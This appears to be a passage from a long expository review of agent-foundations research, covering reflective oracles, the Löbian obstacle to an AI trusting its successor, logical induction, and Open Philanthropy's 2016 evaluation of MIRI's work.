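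A question to the oracle consists of a program *M*, an input *x* and a probability *p*. The oracle must answer 1 if *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, and 0 if *M* outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. In all other cases it may answer either way or at random. These cases include those where *M* outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*, and can also include those where *M* might run forever without any output.

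No computer program can be a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the oracle's behaviour, although nobody can tell at any given time how close they are.

They used the oracle on a problem in game theory that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had raised in 1993. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can learn to predict other agents if it gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the policies they really follow. If the others are also working out the best response to their own beliefs, each agent has to consider policies as sophisticated as its own. This is difficult because a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than whatever it is predicting.

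Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so these beliefs are consistent. But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a policy that neither had considered.

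With a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a set of policies that contains every computable policy and also the best responses to a very wide range of beliefs about the set. They also showed that Bayesian agents that don't know the rules of their environment may avoid an action that looks dangerous and never find out that it was safe. Agents in this position explore more if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely each seems, and acting as if it were true. If all the agents do this, their behaviour approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy alone.

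So an agent can have consistent beliefs about others as powerful as itself. That is part of what it would need to judge a successor, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the successor will keep the agent's goals. An equilibrium also doesn't have to be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the players may end up defecting forever.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, returned to the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The paper concedes that the 2016 version did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. The 2016 version had concentrated on Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had asked about Bayesian agents. Its title called the result a solution, but counting the theorem as a finished one would have slightly overstated the progress.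 The new paper proves that Bayesian agents approach an ε-Nash equilibrium when they play a known game repeatedly. It also describes an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* extends the idea by proving that a similar oracle exists for agents that are part of the universe they predict, and so must predict themselves as well as one another. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, Wyeth and Hutter call a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to agents of this kind. But they see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it isn't clear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement. This matters for the original problem because one of the main reasons to build a successor is to get an agent that can think faster or further,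 which an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need.

### Whether the obstacle matters for AI that doesn't use proofs

No leading AI system decides what to do by searching for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein expected this, but gave two reasons for starting with logic anyway. First, people already use formal proof when software must be extremely reliable, as in an aircraft's autopilot, so an AI system might do the same before making a risky change to itself. Second, they said that many of the obstacles had reappeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

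In 2016, Soares added the more general argument that real systems will use rules of thumb, and a rule of thumb that approximates a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either. The self-reference behind Löb's theorem can also cause trouble outside formal logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents (2024)* gives some support to the view that the problem is widespread by showing that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem. But all of these are logics, so the result is little evidence about neural networks.

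Christiano, who had helped Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refine their results at a MIRI workshop in 2012, argued in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that the obstacle was unlikely to matter much. Christiano reasoned that an AI system that shares people's values and estimates things as well as they do can also estimate the value of building a successor, and has no reason to get this wrong in any predictable direction. Christiano concluded that developers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could leave it to the AI.

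One objection is that even a small chance of error becomes dangerous over a long series of changes. Christiano replied that the series might be short. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the system has made the earlier work obsolete. The old system can also watch the new one work before handing over. Another worry is that an AI system that wrongly rejects some valid kind of reasoning will design successors that reject it too. Christiano thought that a good reasoner would come to accept any kind of reasoning that led to accurate predictions.

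Christiano also denied that an agent needs to assume as an axiom that its own beliefs are true. People trust themselves because they have usually been right, and they treat their earlier judgements as evidence that new information can outweigh. For example, an agent that notices it has assigned 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%" can change its mind. This is a good description of how people cope, but it isn't a theory of when such trust is justified, and Christiano agreed that nobody had one.

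Soares accepted much of this. He thought a principled probabilistic reasoner probably wouldn't face similar problems, and observed that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He said MIRI studied self-reference mainly to understand reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI's later theory of logical induction describes reasoners that learn to trust their own future beliefs. The remaining disagreement was about how hard it would be to align advanced AI without understanding such reasoning. Given Soares's concession, the Löbian obstacle serves more as evidence of a gap in the theory of reasoning than as a forecast that AI systems will get stuck. That gap matters only if alignment depends on the theory.

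In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objected on different grounds to the hope that proofs would provide very high confidence. To prove anything about the world, an agent has to assume prior probabilities for different environments and for the reliability of its own memory. Since these assumptions are arbitrary, Hibbard argued, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The objection is weaker for a proof that a program will never overwrite a file, which depends on little more than the hardware working properly, but the goals people care about most concern the world outside the program.

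### Recent work on trusting a successor

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic agents, but he didn't prove that they tile, meaning that their properties would last. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

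One of their assumptions is very strong. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up published by Daily Alignment, describes it as requiring the agent to know without error which choice will later look best. But Soares and Fallenstein had ruled out knowing a smarter successor's choices in advance. The follow-up shows that if the agent's knowledge is off by ε, the final result is off by no more than ε, so small errors don't grow. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will tile, however, because the error might never shrink.

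Meanwhile, AI systems that modify themselves already exist, and their designers rely on tests. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, discusses a more practical descendant, in which coding agents edit their own code and produce a branching tree of versions. Earlier methods concentrated on the versions that scored best on programming tests, assuming that these would also lead to the best later versions. They relied on this assumption where the Gödel machine required a proof. The assumption is much easier to apply, but a good score on a programming test is little evidence of whether a version will keep its predecessor's goals.

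*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that, with recent progress in software verification and language models, self-modifying programs could be required to supply a proof with every change. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system has a similar arrangement, and such a requirement would make their work more relevant than it looked in 2016. It would work best for properties that engineers can state precisely, but nobody has precisely stated what it means for a neural network to keep the goals people intended.

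The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI system capable of improving itself has much the same reasons to fear a more capable system as people do, even if that system is its own improved version. He therefore expects such systems to avoid self-improvement in many cases. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated an agent's inability to approve its successor as a defect to repair, but on Salib's view a similar reluctance could give people more time. He allows that some systems might not recognise the danger, and that others might solve the alignment problem for themselves and then improve themselves.

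## Logical induction: probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

Agents that rely on proofs are limited by Löb's theorem, but people often reason well without proofs. A mathematician can think that a conjecture is probably true, and a programmer can be fairly sure, before running a program, that it will finish. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), published by MIRI, presents a theory of this kind of reasoning. It proposes a standard for the beliefs of a reasoner with limited time to think, gives an algorithm that meets the standard, and proves that any reasoner meeting the standard has many other good properties.

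### Why ordinary probability theory fails

Someone who knows which program a computer is running can be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, in which case they have to look at the coin to find out. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which they could work out just by thinking but haven't had time to.

Probability theory has good rules for the coin but leaves no room for uncertainty about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. In logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of φ too, even if they have never calculated a digit of pi. The laws of probability thus describe a reasoner who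 knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

One repair is to apply the law only after someone has proved that A implies B, but that leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. *Logical Induction*, a set of slides by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues with the same title as the paper, illustrates what a theory should explain. The probability that a ten-sided die will land on 7 stays at 10% however long anyone thinks about it, but the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might be 10% after a minute's thought, 1% after a day's, and 0% in the limit. A good theory should also imply that starting at 50% would have been worse than starting at 10%.

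Philosophers often defend the laws of probability with an argument about betting. Suppose someone sells two tickets for 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A customer can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1 in any weather. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book, and a reasoner can avoid all Dutch books only by obeying the laws of probability.

This standard is too strict for mathematical statements, because a bookmaker who knows even one mathematical fact that the reasoner hasn't worked out can guarantee a win. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had therefore called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues found one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

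### The criterion

In this model, a list of proved theorems grows every day. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Each day the reasoner gives every mathematical statement a price between $0 and $1, at which it must both buy and sell shares. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%.

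A trader is a program that sees the prices and places orders. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- It runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes on day *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*⁵, times a constant.
- Its orders vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price never makes it switch abruptly from buying to selling.

Many of a trader's shares will be in statements that nobody has proved or disproved, so its net worth on day *n* can have more than one possible value. A value is possible if it results from labelling statements true or false in a way that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

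A logical inductor is a reasoner that satisfies the logical induction criterion, meaning that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this condition informally as there being no polynomial-time strategy "with finite risk tolerance that earns unbounded profits".

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader could in principle lose everything it has paid. After that, each new share guarantees a profit of 50 cents, so the trader's total profit grows without limit.

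A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved or disproved. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove or disprove either one alone. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader can repeat this as long as the prices don't change.

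### How the algorithm works

A program that satisfies the criterion has to resist infinitely many traders, so it isn't obvious that one exists. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by combining the traders into a single trader and then finding prices that this trader can't exploit.

1. *List the traders.* The algorithm goes through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. It runs the program for the time allowed, and if the program hasn't produced a valid set of orders by then, it places none. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
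2. *Cap their budgets.* For each trader *k* and each whole number *b*, the algorithm makes a version of the trader that can never lose more than *b* dollars. It does this by shrinking any order that could take the trader over its limit.
3. *Combine them.* A "trading firm" copies all these versions at once, but scales down the orders of trader *k* with budget *b* by a factor of 2^(*k*+*b*). Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so the firm has only finitely many strategies to run on any one day.
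4. *Find prices the firm can't beat.* Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no money, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The weights in the third step limit the firm's total possible loss to $2, because the sum of *b*/2^(*k*+*b*) over all *k* and *b* is 2. If some trader could make unlimited profits with a limited budget, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them, which is also unlimited. So if the firm can't exploit the prices, no trader on the list can.

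The fourth step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In the form needed here, it states that a continuous rule that turns each list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list must leave at least one list unchanged. The rule in this case adds to each price the number of shares that the firm would buy at that price, counting sales as negative, and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought)).

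Suppose there is only one statement, and at price *p* the firm buys 3 × (0.6 − *p*) shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The rule leaves *p* unchanged at 60 cents, where the firm doesn't trade. If the firm instead buys one share at any price, the rule pushes the price to $1, where the firm can't profit because a share is worth at most $1. In general, at a fixed point the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit, whichever statements turn out to be true.

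A program can't always find the fixed point exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm could make at most 1/2^*n* dollars on day *n*. Adding 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never gives more than $1, so the firm's total profits stay limited. This completes the proof that the algorithm is a logical inductor.

Brouwer's theorem is also the reason for the continuity condition. For the statement "on day *n*, the price of this statement is below 50 cents", no price would be stable if a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise. If the trader has to change its orders gradually as the price changes, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

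Some of these ideas predate logical induction. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used a betting market as a learning algorithm in 2012, and an earlier method called defensive forecasting also chose predictions by anticipating the bets against them. Solomonoff's ideal predictor likewise combines many experts, but each expert has to predict every observation. A trader in a logical inductor can contribute without any model of what the statements mean. For example, it can buy both φ and "not φ" when together they cost less than $1.

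### A far-off digit of pi

One example is the series of statements "digit number A(*n*) of pi is a 7", where A(*n*) grows extremely fast. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, whose value is already too large to write out in full at *n* = 4. The statement for day *n* is quick to write down, but calculating the digit would take far too long.

Suppose that 7 turns up in a tenth of these places, that no efficient method can pick out places where it is more or less common, and that the reasoner keeps returning to a price of 8 cents or less. Whenever it does, a trader can buy some of each new statement, while holding no more than one share in total whose outcome is still unknown. About one share in ten eventually pays $1, so the trader gains at least 2 cents per share on average. It can do this forever, so it exploits the reasoner. If the price kept returning to 12 cents, another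 trader could sell instead.

A logical inductor's price for statement *n* on day *n* must therefore approach 10 cents. Much later, when the digit's value appears among the theorems, the statement's price moves to $0 or $1. If an efficient method could identify which digits were 7s, some trader on the list would use it, and the early prices would come to reflect it.

The theorem gives the right probability if the digits of pi are hard to predict, but it doesn't prove that they are. It also gives no date by which the price will be close to 10 cents, which is a serious limitation.

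### What else follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient traders can't exploit it. Ten others then followed. Satisfying these properties is better evidence of progress than satisfying a list written after the theorem, since many of them had been proposed decades earlier. No reasoner could satisfy all 17, because some contradict one another. For instance, no computable method can both have fully consistent beliefs in the limit and become certain of a general statement, such as "every number has this property", whenever all its instances are true.

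Most of the proofs have the same form as the pi example, with a trader that would make unlimited money if the property failed.

The price of each statement converges to a limit. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. A statement that the theory can neither prove nor disprove gets a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but if the statement were true, the shares would be worth an unlimited amount.

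*Learning provable patterns early.* Suppose a fast program can write down a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, even though proving them takes longer and longer. Writing P*ₙ* for the prices on day *n*, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) → 1.

The reasoner comes to believe each theorem by about the day someone can state it, which may be long before anyone can prove it. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one.

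A logical inductor also learns relationships between statements. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The inductor learns to give the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, even while it cannot determine which output is correct.

*Calibration.* Among the statements to which a logical inductor assigns a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true, provided that the proportion converges. It may not converge if, for example, the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit of pi per block determines whether its statements are all true or all false. A sensible reasoner would give each statement 50%, but after a large block of true statements, far more than half of the statements so far would be true. In general, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error returns close to zero infinitely often. They prove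 that it stays close to zero if a fast program can check the earlier answers before the reasoner has to make its next prediction.

*Self-trust.* A logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are, and it learns to respect its future ones. Roughly,

P(φ now, given that P(φ later) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". If it supposes that it will later give φ more than 95%, it already gives φ about 95% or more on that supposition. It can still make an exception for paradoxes. For the statement "my price on day *n* will be below 80 cents", its price on day *n* approaches 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

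### How much of the problem of self-trust this solves

The last property is the most relevant to the Löbian obstacle. A logical inductor never proves that its own reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. It learns from experience that its later beliefs are usually better. Similarly, it learns to expect, by day *n*, that no proof of up to 10^*n* symbols derives a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and the same holds for any other length that a program can compute from *n*. But it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent in general.

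This is an advance on the agents that could approve only successors with weaker theories. It shows that a precise theory can include self-trust without contradiction. But it covers only part of what an agent needs to know about a successor. The later beliefs in the theorem come from the same algorithm after more computation, while a real successor might run a different one. A logical inductor also has no goals and takes no actions, so the theorem does not address whether a successor would keep its predecessor's goals.

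### The limits of the theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force while simulating a growing number of traders. They did not specify its exact running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, but they described it as "abysmal".

The lack of a deadline is harder to fix. "Logical Induction" proves that no program can calculate, for every provable statement and every distance, a day after which a logical inductor's price for the statement will stay within that distance of $1. Suppose there were such a program. Then we could decide whether any statement φ is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a day, after the deadline calculated for some distance, when the price of φ is further than that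 distance from $1. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ isn't provable, its price settles below $1, so the second succeeds. One search would therefore always end and tell us whether φ is provable, but no program can decide this for every statement.

This result applies to every logical inductor, so faster computers or better programming can't avoid it. It doesn't rule out useful deadlines for particular kinds of statement. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested studying the trade-off between running time and learning speed.

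A logical inductor can also be badly wrong for any finite period. If someone set all its prices on day 23 to zero, it would still satisfy the criterion, because traders could make only a finite profit that day. The same holds if its prices are nonsense for the first billion days. The criterion therefore gives little assurance to people who have to rely on a system on a particular day.

The algorithm also can't focus its computation on a question somebody cares about, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Nor is it guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. This matters for decision theory, because an agent that runs a fixed program has to consider what would happen if the program gave an output that it won't in fact give. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a logical inductor might do well on such questions while it was still unsure of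 the answer, but they couldn't prove it.

### Is the criterion itself the right one?

A later criticism concerns the definition of a logical inductor. Whether a reasoner meets the definition depends on the list of theorems it faces. A designer who knew the list in advance could build that knowledge into the prices, and the reasoner could then satisfy the criterion without having learned anything. On this view, the interesting property is that a single method satisfies the criterion for every list a program can generate. The 2016 algorithm has this property. The criticism therefore does not affect the theorem, but it implies that the paper centers on a weaker condition than the one that makes the result valuable.

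This view came up in a discussion of a puzzling result. The prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit look like the best possible beliefs, but a reasoner that used them from the first day would fail the criterion. Roughly, a trader could go through a series of statements that no theorem will ever settle, individually or in combination, and pick the cheaper of each statement and its negation. The claim that its first *k* picks are all true would cost at most 1/2^*k* dollars. The trader could therefore buy one share in every such claim for at most $1 in total, and no theorem would ever rule out that all the claims were true. Unlike an ordinary logical inductor, the reasoner couldn't respond by changing its prices.

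Someone who wants to allow fixed prices can weaken the criterion. According to an account of unpublished work, the weaker and original criteria become equivalent once a method has to work for every list. Sam Eisenstat found most of the proof, which may need further technical assumptions. If the result is right, the puzzle matters little for the universal version. The equivalence would also suggest that the researchers had found a fairly natural concept, since weakening the criterion in this way wouldn't change which methods qualify.

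### What researchers hoped for in 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues didn't expect anyone to run their algorithm. They compared it to Solomonoff's predictor. No computer can run that predictor, but its basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in machine learning. The researchers hoped logical induction would lead to a similar approach for reasoning about mathematics and programs.

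They also thought logical inductors could already replace the all-knowing reasoners in theoretical models of games, markets and AI systems. They hoped for a safety benefit too, because practical AI systems will rely on approximations, and engineers might find it easier to make these reliable if they could relate them to an ideal algorithm that behaves well. Their example was a method for training neural networks that its designers could relate to Bayesian inference.

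The result made its discoverers more optimistic about their methods. Andrew Critch had not expected a solution of this kind "for at least a decade", according to the slides. Critch concluded that turning philosophical questions into mathematics was more fruitful than it had seemed, and that the same approach might work for decision theory. The theorem was also part of the reason Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017.

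Critch was a little more cautious in a later set of slides, *Recent Work on Agent Foundations for Robust and Beneficial AI*. The earlier slides had proposed using logical inductors to "pose and solve new problems in AI alignment", while the later ones proposed using them to ask new questions about it. Garrabrant and colleagues had written that the theory could be used to refine game theory and economics for artificial agents, whereas Critch wrote that such models "could help expand these fields". Both sets of slides listed similar lessons, all about what is possible in principle, for example that self-trust doesn't have to lead to paradox.

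### What came of it

The clearest follow-up work to logical induction is theoretical. Abram Demski and others used logical inductors to re-examine old puzzles in decision theory, this time with a reasoner that a computer could run. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory for agents that make decisions as well as predictions. Their agents keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict. Such agents learn to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of pi at its average payoff. The theory also covers games between these agents, which is a step towards replacing the all-knowing players of game theory. In the learning-theoretic agenda, an algorithm that updates its beliefs in a similar way has a proved bound on its regret,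 meaning the reward it loses by not knowing its environment from the start.

These are good signs that the definition was useful to other theorists, but they don't settle whether it helps anyone understand the AI systems people actually train. One sceptic in an online discussion compared decision theory that ignores how much computation it requires to designing a vehicle while ignoring drag, and pointed out that nobody needs Solomonoff's predictor to build a neural network. Someone replied that logical inductors at least take a step towards realistic limits, and that practical systems will come close enough to the criterion for many conclusions to carry over. This person described the view as an intuition, and added that the theory of online learning, which studies algorithms that predict one item at a time, supports much of it.

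The claim is somewhat plausible, because a system that kept making the same serious mistake would give its developers a reason to retrain it, and training tends to remove errors that are easy to detect. However, the criterion doesn't define what it means to nearly satisfy it. Since a logical inductor can assign any probabilities at all for a finite time, no finite set of answers from a trained model could show whether the model satisfies the criterion. To test the claim, researchers would first need a version of the criterion with deadlines, for a limited class of statements and traders.

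They could test some of the derived properties more directly, for instance by asking a language model for the probability that a distant digit of pi is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and checking whether the ten answers add up to 1. They could also check whether its probabilities for hard calculations improve when it has more time to think. These experiments would be worthwhile, but researchers could have proposed them without the theorem, and a good result might be due more to the model's training data than to anything like a market of traders. The experiment that followed from Wyeth's prediction about language models didn't test logical induction, because it concerned Solomonoff's mixture of environments rather than unproved statements.

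Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested a test that depends more closely on their theory. Engineers would choose a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then find roughly stable prices with a standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. They would then check whether the resulting program learned to respect logical patterns. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues called this an empirical question that "remains to be tested". Success would show that the market design is useful in finite time, which none of the theorems can establish.

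## How one funder judged the theorems

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Dewey worked, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It found MIRI's research especially hard to evaluate because few people clearly had the background to judge it, so it set up a review of five recent results. It published most of the reviews of the finished papers, along with its reasons for the grant.

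### The 2016 review

MIRI picked five results from those it considered most noteworthy in the previous 18 months. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the HOL proof system. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: two finished papers (*Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*), an unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its reviewers, might have helped with.

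Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written results. It also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. MIRI had asked it to keep logical induction confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed that result, after seeing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda. At the end, the advisers and staff met for a day to compare impressions.

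Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the external reviewers and the advisers different questions. The reviewers judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. They didn't have to consider AI risk. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and then how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk. This was a good design because a reviewer could rate a theorem highly without having to believe that it reduced AI risk.

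### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy summed up the progress in the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have been much faster. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews.

The advisers generally didn't think that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some thought solving them could help but would be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. In his comments on the reviews, Soares suggested that part of the disagreement was about whether basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. He thought this was more likely than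 the advisers did.

The HOL paper was the exception on quality, but reviewers rated its relevance no better than average. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they didn't expect AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems. The other adviser found it about as promising as typical proposals in the field.

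*Inductive Coherence* did worse. It describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relationships between them and improves with more computation. One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason why these properties were the right ones. The reviewer also suspected that someone who stopped the calculation early would have no general way to tell how close the answer was to its final value. Logical induction has a similar weakness.

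An adviser who reviewed the same paper gave double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good its options are. Researchers noticed this, developed a corrected version, and used it to improve deep learning systems. Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but thought the machine learning community was well placed to do it without MIRI. That is a reasonable argument for dividing up the work, but it doesn't show that MIRI's share was useful.

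The reviewers had trouble judging even whether the theorems were correct, which should be the easiest thing to judge about a theorem. One external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found several problems in the proof and concluded that the validity of the results "cannot be established", but suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

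Soares also agreed that neither of the two finished papers on logical uncertainty was very compelling alone. He had thought of them as a single result. One paper's method respects logical relationships, and the other's learns from frequencies, such as how often a digit of pi is a 5. MIRI's researchers found that the simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible, and their attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Reviewers who graded each paper separately could easily miss this connection, and most of them had no way of knowing about logical induction.

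In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair", arguing that a large part of MIRI's contribution was to state problems in technical terms for the first time, after which the solution may not be hard. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about this too, and quoted the external reviewer's doubts about whether the definitions in *Inductive Coherence* suited the problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted the point but still disagreed with Open Philanthropy about what to conclude when researchers can't explain clearly why their work is valuable. As Cotton-Barratt saw it, Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that the work might not have much value. Cotton-Barratt was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because people at MIRI had repeatedly failed to explain how decision theory could matter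 for AI safety, and then succeeded more than a year later.

### MIRI's forecast of its own reviews

Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares put the chance that an external reviewer would call the work "good" at 25% for Kosoy's draft, 20% for *Inductive Coherence*, 10% for the HOL paper and 8% for *Asymptotic Convergence*. The response was lukewarm overall, as he expected, but he had given one of his lowest figures to the paper that impressed reviewers most.

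According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted, more generally, that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If that is right, a bad review is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would give a bad review 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 90% of the time if it hadn't. A funder who initially thought real progress was 50% likely should lower that estimate to about 47% after a bad review. A good review would be more informative and should raise the estimate to about 67%.

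But a group that had achieved nothing could also correctly predict bad reviews, so MIRI's prediction is a reason to discount the reviews but not to think well of the research. It also weakens the case for using theorems as evidence at all, since according to MIRI, a stranger who can check a proof would still need long conversations to see whether it is progress. Dewey had many such conversations and remained unconvinced. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the discussions it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

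In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky questioned whether difficulty was even a good sign. He expected any technique people could use in a safe AI system to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and reviewers to think they could have come up with it themselves. He thought a hard-looking proof showed where MIRI was still confused. If so, the reviewers' admiration for the HOL paper counts for little. Engineers will plausibly get more use out of simple ideas than complicated ones, but many simple ideas are obvious or useless, and Yudkowsky's remark doesn't help a funder tell which ones are valuable.

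### The first grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because of its reservations about the research. It thought one could argue for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, it might bring more technical people into a neglected field, and its senior staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also took seriously that its verdict might be wrong. It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

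The funder expected to renew the grant after a year but to review it more strictly after two. By then it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit.

### One very positive review

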